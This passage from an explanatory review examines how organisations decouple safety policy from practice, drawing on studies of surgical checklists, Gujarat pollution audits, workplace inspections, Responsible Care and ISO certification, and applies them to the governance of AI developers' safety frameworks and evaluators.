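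*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) uses interviews and public documents to trace a similar process among banks that had signed the Equator Principles, a standard for limiting the social and environmental damage done by large projects they finance. At first, some people described the standard as a success because it was spreading fast, while critics called it a failure because it made little difference to the banks' work. Over time, both accounts gave way to one of gradual commitment. In answering their critics, the banks indirectly admitted the gap between the standard and their practice, and ended up promising to close it.

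Haack and colleagues report tentative support for the idea that such hypocrisy is temporary. They tracked what people said, and a bank can become sincerely committed without its loans doing less damage. The shift from hypocrisy to commitment also seems to need critics who keep comparing the bank's words with its conduct. Regulators may not supply that pressure. *Do policymakers mean what they say?* argues that policymakers are often acting for show themselves, although decoupling theorists normally assume that they want organisations to take the rules seriously.

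Closing the gap between policy and practice can also be painful. Tim Hallett (2010) studied an American primary school where teachers had long run their classrooms largely as they saw fit, despite the official language of accountability. A new head began to enforce accountability, which caused turmoil as teachers lost routines that had made their work predictable. The study shows that making people follow a long-ignored policy is itself a large change to their work, though it covers only one school and doesn't show that the old routines taught children better.

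An organisation's practice can diverge from its safety policy without anyone intending it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded locally without coordinating, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged unplanned. Division of labour can also keep people in any one department from seeing the whole risk, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Evidence that staff ignored a safety rule is therefore not enough to establish that anyone meant the rule to be for show.

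A gap between written rules and practice can make work safer. If engineers at the hypothetical developer unofficially run monthly checks while the framework requires a test only every six months, those checks may be the company's best protection. Meyer and Rowan likewise saw decoupling as a way for organisations to adapt their work to practical needs without changing their formal structure.

But this kind of discretion is fragile. The engineers may leave, and their successors will find only the six-month rule. Outsiders can't easily tell useful departures from careless ones, and the employee in the nitrogen case also believed he was helping. Fixing the problem privately also removes the pressure to amend the document, so other teams that rely on it never learn that it is wrong.

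### Can more governance mean less control?

In June 2026 Frimpong applied this tradition to AI. The Governance Inversion Hypothesis holds that, as AI grows more complex and regulation expands, organisations may acquire more visible governance while losing control of their systems, meaning the actual ability to decide how a system behaves, whether to deploy it and when to change it. In an inversion a new committee makes things worse, whereas in ordinary decoupling it may simply be idle.

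Frimpong proposes four mechanisms. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans could show all of them:

- Authority fragments. The technology team runs the system, lawyers manage liability, compliance staff interpret the regulations, another team looks after the data, and nobody clearly owns the decision to switch it off.
- Symbolic governance expands. The bank sets up an ethics committee that can advise but not veto.
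- Control moves outside. A vendor owns the model and updates it in ways that the bank can't fully see, though the bank still answers for the results.
- Authority is paralysed. When the system starts refusing the wrong people, reviews and fear of liability delay any response.

Frimpong's paper is conceptual, with no data and six propositions that Frimpong presents as exploratory. One of them is nearly true by definition. Frimpong proposes that organisations with extensive formal governance but little concentrated authority are more likely to experience inversion, but that condition already includes most of what Frimpong means by inversion. The causal claim is more interesting but harder to establish, because complex AI could produce both the committees and the loss of control without either causing the other. A fair test would compare organisations that use similar AI under heavier and lighter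 regulation, and measure how long each takes to shut down a faulty system.

Frimpong mainly has in mind banks, hospitals, insurers and public bodies that depend on outside suppliers. A company that builds its own models loses much less control to vendors, but the other mechanisms could still apply. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders may reject, so it resembles the advisory committees on Frimpong's list of warning signs. Whether the group is symbolic depends on how often the leaders overrule it and what they do when following its advice would hurt the business.

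### What each account predicts about revisions

If rigidity is the problem, a company would probably revise its framework rarely and late, and would have little reason to hide the few changes it made.

Policy-practice decoupling predicts that a company's written rules will follow outside opinion. Adding commitments wins the company approval and places little burden on it while nobody checks. The company also has little reason to weaken a rule that nobody obeys, so if it quietly loosens one just before a launch, someone inside was probably taking that rule seriously. Once outsiders start to check, however, the company has to keep its commitments or delete them.

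Means-ends decoupling should produce the constant reform that Bromley and Powell describe, with more procedures and records but no clear fall in risk. A company that is learning would tighten or loosen its rules as the evidence required. It might have good reasons to withhold the details of a biological test, but it would not need to hide that the rule had changed.

The published revisions of AI frameworks allow a test of these predictions, rule by rule.

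| Account | How often the framework changes | In which direction | How openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigidity | Rarely, and long after conditions change | Little change of any kind | Openly, since there is little to hide |
| Policy-practice decoupling | When outside expectations change | Towards more impressive commitments, until someone checks | With publicity for additions, and quietly for any deletions |
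| Means-ends decoupling | Often | Towards more procedures and more measurable tasks | Openly, with proof of activity but little proof of effect |
| Plain learning | When new evidence arrives | Stricter or looser, depending on the evidence | Openly, with reasons and admitted mistakes |

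## Experiments on checklists, audits, inspections and accountability

If people follow a rule only for show, it should not change the number of deaths and injuries or the amount of pollution. Researchers have tested for this by introducing a surgical checklist in some places earlier than in others, and by changing who audits pollution in India while keeping the rules the same. Psychologists have also studied in the laboratory how people treat procedures when someone will judge them afterwards.

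### One checklist, three results

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirm aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. They check that they have the right patient and body part, introduce themselves by name and role, make sure any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and count the sponges and needles.

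In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including London, Toronto, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist through lectures, written materials and visits, and then recorded outcomes for another 3,955 patients. They had no comparison group because staff who learned the checklist in one operating theatre would have used it in others.

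Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues came closer to a true experiment in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in random order, three to four weeks apart. In this "stepped-wedge" design, each specialty's patients from before the switch serve as its comparison group, and the staggered start helps separate the checklist's effect from other changes that year. The trial covered 2,212 operations before the switch and 3,083 after it.

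Ontario's government pressed hospitals to use a surgical safety checklist by requiring them, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they did so. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgery at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The study was not randomised, but it included hospitals that would not have volunteered for a trial.

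| Study | Complications | Deaths | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight cities | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | Chance is an unlikely explanation for either fall (P < 0.001 and P = 0.003) |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 19.9% before, 12.4% after | 1.6% before, 1.0% after | Complications fell by 5.5 to 9.5 percentage points; for deaths the range runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.2 |
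| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 3.86% before, 3.82% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after | The odds of a complication changed by between −10% and +3%, and the odds of death by between −20% and +3% |

The studies defined complications differently, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

In the eight-city study, complications fell even at two hospitals where staff didn't follow safety steps more consistently after the checklist was introduced. Haynes and colleagues tracked six steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital in a rich country, staff took all six for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. At another, the share of patients who got all six steps dropped from 67 to 64 per cent, and complications still fell. The checklist may have worked through team briefings, which the researchers couldn't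 measure. But staff may also have taken more care because they knew that someone was counting complications (a Hawthorne effect). The figures improved whether or not an observer was in the theatre, but this doesn't rule out a Hawthorne effect, because the unobserved teams filled in the study's data sheets themselves.

The Norwegian trial randomised the order of only five specialties, which left a lot to chance. Haugen and colleagues also did not calculate how similar the patients within each specialty were, so their confidence intervals may be too narrow. Orthopaedic patients, who have far fewer complications than heart and chest patients, made up 33 per cent of operations before the checklist and 55 per cent after. After adjusting for this difference and for age, health, urgency and date, the odds of a complication were still 1.95 times as high without the checklist (95 per cent confidence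 interval 1.59 to 2.40).

That adjusted figure leaves out 820 operations in which staff completed only part of the checklist or none of it. Based on the published percentages, about 15 per cent of those operations led to complications, compared with 11.5 per cent when staff completed the full checklist and 20 per cent before it was introduced. Completing part of the checklist may be better than completing none of it, or part of the improvement may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

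*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study, examined what staff did differently. At one of the two hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5 to 63.1 per cent, and surgical infections fell from 7.4 to 3.6 per cent. The increase in antibiotic use is too small to explain the fall in infections. Even if antibiotics had prevented every infection among those extra 9 per cent of patients, infections would have fallen by about a tenth rather than by half, unless those patients were unusually prone to infection. Staff also used warming blankets more often, which was associated with fewer infections, but that increase was small too.

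The Norwegian researchers had also expected the checklist to improve safety culture in the operating theatres. In a parallel study they found no such improvement, although teams reported handling complex situations better. If the fall in complications was real, a rule can reduce harm without first changing how people think about safety.

### Why Ontario saw so little

Ontario's hospitals may have signed the checklist form without doing the checks. They reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 per cent from then on, but usually a member of the hospital's own staff decided whether a team had completed it. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the figures in an editorial accompanying the study, which The Hospitalist excerpted under the heading *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Completion rates elsewhere gave him good reason for doubt.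 Norwegian staff completed the whole checklist in 73 per cent of operations during a closely watched trial, and Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the figure was 39 per cent after the checklist became mandatory.

But inflated completion figures don't prove that treating the checklist as a formality hid a real benefit. In the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77 per cent among patients whose teams completed the checklist and did not fall among the others. However, teams are more likely to skip the checklist when a patient arrives bleeding heavily, and such patients are already more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the gap.

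They also ran a rough test of the ceremonial explanation. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early gained no more than those that waited until reporting was about to begin. If the explanation were right, the early adopters should have gained more, because they were presumably keener on the checklist. The date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm, and 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had run some kind of training or special programme, but the result is still evidence against the idea that the checklist would have worked if it had not been mandatory.

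Urbach and colleagues argue that their study, with 200,000 operations, was large enough to detect a benefit from the checklist. They are right about a benefit of the size that earlier studies had reported. Three before-and-after studies together put the relative risk of death at 0.57, with a range of 0.42 to 0.76. The range for the odds ratio for death in Ontario, 0.80 to 1.03, doesn't overlap with it.

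The Ontario results are weaker evidence against a modest benefit. With this many operations and a death rate of about 0.7 per cent, a study would almost always detect a true 20 per cent fall in deaths, but a true 10 per cent fall only about half the time. (This assumes that operations in the same hospital are independent, which makes the study seem more sensitive than it was.) Ontario recorded a fall of about 8 per cent. If the fall was real, it amounted to some 64 fewer deaths every three months, which would be well worth the few minutes of talking that the checklist takes.

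A ceiling effect, meaning that surgery was already too safe to improve much, probably doesn't explain the Ontario result. Three-fifths of the patients went home the same day and a fifth were having eye operations, but those who stayed in hospital had plenty of room for improvement. Before the checklist 1.71 per cent of them died, slightly more than in the eight-city study, and afterwards 1.58 per cent did. A ceiling effect should have produced a larger proportional drop among these riskier patients than among patients overall, but the two drops were about the same, and both could be chance. Norway's hospitals are also well funded, and complications there fell by more than a third.

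The most likely explanation is that the checklist helps somewhat, but less than the uncontrolled studies suggested. Careless use may have removed part of the benefit in Ontario, but nobody measured how carefully teams there used it. *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers* summarises later evidence from 48 Italian public hospitals, which is consistent with a modest effect. Hospitals that followed the checklist more closely had slightly fewer readmissions and fewer long stays, but no fewer deaths.

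Sending independent observers unannounced to a sample of operations would have shown how much of Ontario's reported compliance was real. Economists used a similar method to check factory audits in India.

### Who pays the auditor

The state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains. The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the measurements and laboratory tests at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

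Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the terms for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For those factories:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
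- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Late in the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of the factories under the old system. For soot and dust, the auditors at these factories had reported 93 per cent of them within the legal limit, including 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59 per cent over the limit and 19 per cent in the band. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings. The new terms cut this by 23 percentage points (the standard error implies a range of roughly 16 to 31), or about four-fifths.

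Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly under the new terms. This is hard to explain by a firm's culture, because the firm would have brought the same culture to both sets of factories. It better fits Michael Power's view that people learn what counts as good work from whoever checks on them.

Factories audited under the new terms also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Their audit results had got worse, however, because auditors had begun to admit violations. An official who judged the reform by audit pass rates would have concluded that it had failed.

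Duflo and colleagues made all four changes at once, so they can't say which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For instance, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who needs to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if somebody repeats them. The reform didn't end false reporting. Auditors working under it still put 39 per cent of factories in the narrow band for soot and dust, while the engineers put 14 per cent there.

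Honest audit reports mattered in Gujarat partly because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. Honest audits might have changed much less if factories had not faced such penalties.

The trial is relevant to the outside evaluators that OpenAI and other AI developers use, when the developer chooses and pays them. The remedy would be hard to copy because it relied on a second team repeating the measurement and getting a comparable number. That is easier with soot than with a judgement about whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon.

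### More inspections, and who decides where

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a second trial in Gujarat at the same time, on government inspections, and reported the results in 2018 in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group from a sample of 960 factories, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing which factories to visit. The factories that received more inspections complied only slightly more.

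Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the extra visits than on the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it inspected those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year, and about half the factories less than once a year. The economists estimated that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. This estimate depends on a mathematical model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less certain than the comparison between the two groups of factories.

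The regulator's discretion in Gujarat evidently did more good than harm, because its staff knew things about the factories that random selection did not take into account. The usual argument for removing such discretion is that officials will abuse it, by taking bribes or sparing their friends. The same state's private auditors had used their freedom to falsify reports, but they had different incentives from the inspectors because they depended on the factories for next year's fee.

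Random inspections had a clearer effect in California. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The cost estimate is probably less reliable, because a few severe injuries can account for much of the cost. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

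The two sets of results are compatible. The government already inspected most Gujarati factories, so the trial measured the value of an extra visit, whereas many of the Californian employers would not otherwise have been inspected. Gujarat's regulator also reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little reason to worry about another visit.

The Californian result is evidence against the view that inspection mainly produces paperwork, because employers who only tidied their records before the inspector arrived would not have had fewer injuries afterwards. But it doesn't show that the inspected firms became better at adapting. A firm may guard a saw because an inspector pointed it out and still be no quicker to notice the next hazard by itself.

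### Judged by procedure or by result

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they made a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out. Compliance culture resembles process accountability but is narrower, because it checks whether people completed every item on a form, while process accountability can also cover how carefully they examined the evidence.

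Shefali Patil, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, examined how accountability affects whether people follow procedures. People who answer for following the procedure tend to stick to it when they should depart from it, and people who answer for results tend to depart from it when they should not. Group norms that favour the opposite behaviour can partly offset these tendencies.

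How much either tendency matters depends on how well people can recognise an exception. Suppose a test gives the right verdict on 80 out of 100 AI models, and an engineer overrules it 20 times. If the test was wrong in 15 of those 20 cases, the number of right verdicts rises to 90, but if it was wrong in only 5, the number falls to 70. Overruling the test improves accuracy only if the engineer is right more than half the time. An organisation whose people judge exceptions poorly is better off with conformity, even though some of it will be mindless.

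Deferring to the test does more harm as the test goes out of date. Someone who has seen managers punish people for departing from it will be slow to learn that it is outdated, because the evidence against the test comes largely from people who doubted it and checked again.

According to threat-rigidity theory, people under threat also fall back on habit. Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly (1985), in *Group Decision Making under Threat*, tested parts of the theory on groups running simulated companies in a business game. The theory predicts that threatened groups will use less information and concentrate control in fewer hands. The threatened groups did use less information, but they did not concentrate control. Players in a business game don't risk their careers or lives, so a real crisis might still centralise control. The result does suggest that the two reactions can occur separately, and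 that a company whose leaders keep consulting widely in an emergency may still be overlooking evidence.

### Whether anyone revises the rule

These experiments measured the effects of imposing or checking a rule. None was designed to measure whether the organisation later changes the rule when it no longer fits. Haynes and colleagues finished within a year, and the main comparison in Ontario stopped six months after each hospital adopted its checklist, which is rarely long enough for a rule to go out of date.

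Three of the eight hospitals in the first checklist study had to start giving antibiotics in the operating theatre instead of on the wards, where delays were common. The checklist's antibiotics item had exposed a fault in the hospitals' procedures, much as Adler and Borys would expect of an enabling rule. Hospitals also edited the checklist when they adopted it. The Norwegian version had 20 items, and nine of the 92 Ontario hospitals that supplied their checklists had written their own. Results in Ontario did not vary much with the version, though nine hospitals are too few to show whether checklists work better when hospitals write their own.

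Gujarat's audit system lasted although the people concerned knew it didn't work. Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator gave most reports only a formal review. The factories asked the High Court to scrap the requirement, and lost. The system could have kept its old terms without anyone being attached to rules, because a court had created it, the factories could satisfy it cheaply, and the auditors made a living from it.

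A direct test of adaptation would have to change the conditions after a rule was established. Suppose 60 hospitals have used the same checklist for two years. In half of them, chosen at random, managers judge each operating theatre by its completed forms, and in the other half by its infections. New research then shows that a common antibiotic needs two hours to work instead of one, which makes one checklist item wrong. The researcher records how long each hospital takes to notice the error and to amend the item, and what staff do in the meantime.

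If the hospitals that count forms notice the problem as soon as those that count infections but amend the item later, judging work by forms is slowing revision. If they notice it later, the cause is what they pay attention to, and faster approval would not help much. The hospitals that count infections might do worse in another way, if staff quietly change the timing without correcting the printed list that newcomers follow.

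There are too few AI developers for a trial of this kind to compare them with one another, but a single large developer could run one among its own evaluation teams. It could judge some teams on whether they complete the prescribed tests and others on whether they find dangerous abilities planted in a model, and then make one of the prescribed tests obsolete.

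## Statistical studies of safety and management standards

Statistical studies of industrial records can follow the same companies for ten or twenty years, far longer than most experiments last, and through changes of technology and management. But companies choose whether to adopt a standard, so researchers have to work out whether the standard changed the companies that adopted it or attracted companies that already differed from the rest.

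### Patents in photography and paint

The most direct test of whether compliance crowds out adaptation looked at inventions rather than safety. *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), by Mary Benner and Michael Tushman, tracked patents and ISO 9000 certificates in the photography and paint industries over 20 years. ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for quality management. A certified company writes down how it does its work, checks that staff do it that way, and has an outside auditor confirm this. Benner and Tushman expected these practices to make a company's routines more uniform, and so to favour inventions that improve on what the company already does.

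Benner and Tushman sorted patents by the earlier patents each one cites. They classed a patent as exploitative, meaning that it builds on familiar knowledge, if it mostly cites the company's own patents or ones the company has cited before. They classed it as exploratory if all its citations are new to the company. In both industries, companies with more ISO 9000 activity produced more exploitative patents, and those patents made up a larger share of their total.

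The share of a company's patents that are familiar can rise without any fall in the number of exploratory ones. If a company files 40 familiar and 60 exploratory patents before certification, and 80 and 60 afterwards, the familiar share rises from 40 to 57 per cent. Certification also may not have caused the shift, because a company whose technology is maturing has good reasons both to standardise its work and to file incremental patents.

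In a later theoretical article, *Exploitation, exploration, and process management* (2003), Benner and Tushman argue that process management benefits organisations in stable settings but is fundamentally inconsistent with anything beyond incremental change. A developer's models may change every few months, but most revisions of a safety framework are incremental. Shortening a test interval from six months to three, for example, needs no new knowledge, and a company with good process management may do it sooner because someone is responsible for reviewing the procedure. The argument is more worrying where a developer needs a kind of test that nobody has invented yet.

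### Responsible Care and pollution

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to the AI frameworks than any ISO standard is. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how the programme worked in its first decade. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify what results they had to achieve. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but let each decide by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called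 this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and industry branch, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. The companies that joined the Responsible Care programme were larger, better known and dirtier than the others. Comparing emission levels would therefore have made the programme look bad even if it worked, so King and Lenox compared rates of improvement.

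Members improved more slowly than similar non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all lasting differences between companies. But that method relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

King and Lenox's comparison with the years before the programme is harder to dismiss. Measured by company, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster from 1990 than before, while members' fell only about 2 points faster. Measured by plant, members' reductions did speed up, but by less than non-members'. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped non-members more than members by drawing outsiders' attention to non-members. They also concede that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

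The emissions data have another weakness. King and Lenox estimated each plant's size in earlier years partly from the ratio of one year's output to the previous year's, as reported by the plants. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report this ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to deal with selection. The method requires a factor that makes a company more likely to join the programme but doesn't otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow can then meet the programme's demands more cheaply, so it becomes more likely to join, and its Louisiana plant enters the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. This doesn't work for companies with a single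 plant, so for the full sample the researchers used other instruments, including whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

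If Dow carried what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the Louisiana plant would be cleaner and the programme would look better, so this can't explain the increase in pollution. The size of the increase is less certain. The earlier version of the paper found no average reduction in pollution relative to output, and only some of its calculations showed increases, of 7 to 9 per cent. It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution than that it raised it by a sixth. If it did raise pollution, the most likely reason is one that King and Lenox had proposed, that membership worked as a "smoke screen" which made companies look alike and took the pressure off the worst of them.

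The programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the companies set up their programme. A trade association can achieve this by changing public opinion, even if its members' emissions stay the same.

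### Fewer accidents in the same programme

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

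The estimate depends heavily on their statistical model. In the raw figures in their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, member plants had more accidents than non-members (1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12). Under the model, members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the non-member rate. The sample contains only 304 accidents, and the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. When the researchers instead matched each member plant with similar non-members, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 30 per cent.

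Even the smaller figure would be valuable, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran plausibly explain why a programme could reduce accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents saves a company liability and insurance costs, and much of it depends on managers paying attention and workers looking after their own safety. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and the law didn't limit many of the chemicals involved. Chief executives who had to sign a safety report and then face their counterparts at quarterly meetings might well attend to the promises that were cheap and profitable to keep.

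AI frameworks contain a similar mixture. Securing model weights protects the public, but it also protects the developer's most valuable property, so the developer has its own reasons to do it properly. Delaying a launch is mostly against the developer's interests. If the chemical industry is a guide, developers will keep their security commitments better than their commitments to pause.

Responsible Care changed under criticism. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as replying to Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 members also needed third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the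 programme. He adds that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure, impartial checks, and forums where members can negotiate new rules, which implies that strict checking and regular revision go together.

There is little sign that certification made the plants safer. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) compared the change in accidents at member plants with the change at other plants, using data on 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Another possible explanation, suggested by the trial of factory audits in Gujarat, is that an outside check adds little when the company chooses and pays the auditor.

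### Do certified workplaces become safer?

OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. It required workplaces to have procedures for finding and controlling hazards but did not set a maximum number of injuries.

An invented example shows how researchers separate a standard's effect from differences that already existed between plants. Suppose injuries per 100 workers a year fell from 3.8 to 3.0 at plants that became certified, and from 5.2 to 5.0 at plants that did not. The gap between the groups was 1.4 before certification and 2.0 afterwards, so the standard accounts for at most the increase of 0.6. A buyer who saw only the later figures might credit it with the whole 2.0. Even the figure of 0.6 assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace, which is doubtful if a plant seeks a certificate because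 a new manager has started to take safety seriously.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification companies' private records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, they found that already safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. BSI's *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance?* puts the improvement among adopters at 20 per cent. Both companies sell certificates, and BSI calls the outcome "astonishing", but an effect of this size is plausible, since randomly assigned inspections in California cut injuries by about 10 per cent.

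The compliance habits that this research needs to detect can also distort injury records. Employers record their own injuries, and a manager who cares mainly about the numbers can discourage staff from reporting minor ones, such as a sprained wrist. A certified plant may also record injuries more diligently than it did before certification, which would hide a real improvement. Severe injuries are harder to conceal, so a fall in those would be stronger evidence of improved safety than a fall in minor ones.

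Quality standards seem to do less for safety, as one would expect of rules written for another purpose. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, the main standard in the ISO 9000 family. They estimated how likely each company was to adopt the standard in a given year, based partly on its injury costs over the previous two years, and compared adopters with non-adopters that had been about equally likely to adopt it. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

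The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Hannan and Freeman's theory that reliable organisations survive predicts this, but selection could also explain it, since an owner who expects to close next year won't seek certification. Matching on past injuries and size doesn't control for owners' expectations.

*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* compares 92 countries between 1993 and 2012, and finds that a 1 per cent increase in ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04 per cent fall in the workplace injury rate. By that estimate, a doubling of a country's certificates would be associated with a fall of less than 3 per cent. The association was stronger in countries with weak laws on workers' rights. Because countries differ in many other ways, this is weak evidence that certification reduces injuries.

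In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 certified American manufacturers and found larger safety gains where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part of the process spreads quickly to the next. This counts against the idea that written procedures suit only simple work. But a complex factory may still do the same thing every year, so the finding may not address Benner and Tushman's warning, which concerned work that changes.

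### Who carries the standard out

An average over all certified plants mixes those that use the standard with those that only hold the certificate. If half the plants cut pollution by 20 per cent and the other half do nothing, a researcher who can't tell them apart will report an average cut of 10 per cent, which describes neither group.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied American plants certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. They found that plants that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. All the plants held the same certificate, so auditors had evidently passed some where the standard was making little difference. It is still uncertain whether better implementation caused the better performance, because a well-run plant would probably both implement a standard thoroughly and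 pollute less.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied companies that had committed to police themselves under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy. The policy reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if an explicit threat of punishment had prompted the commitment, or if they had poor compliance records.

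King and Lenox had concluded that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions from well-informed outsiders. This is compatible with Short and Toffel's finding if timing matters. A company that makes a promise to escape a penalty achieves its aim by signing, but one that expects inspections the following year still has a reason to do the work. When sixteen AI companies made their promises in Seoul, no regulator was closely monitoring whether they kept them, and Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that this matters more than the promises' sincerity.

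### How often written rules change

None of these studies recorded whether companies rewrote their own rules, but James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou did track rule changes at a university. In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), they used Stanford University's archives to follow its academic and administrative rules over many decades. They modelled how the chance of a rule being created, revised or ended changed over time.

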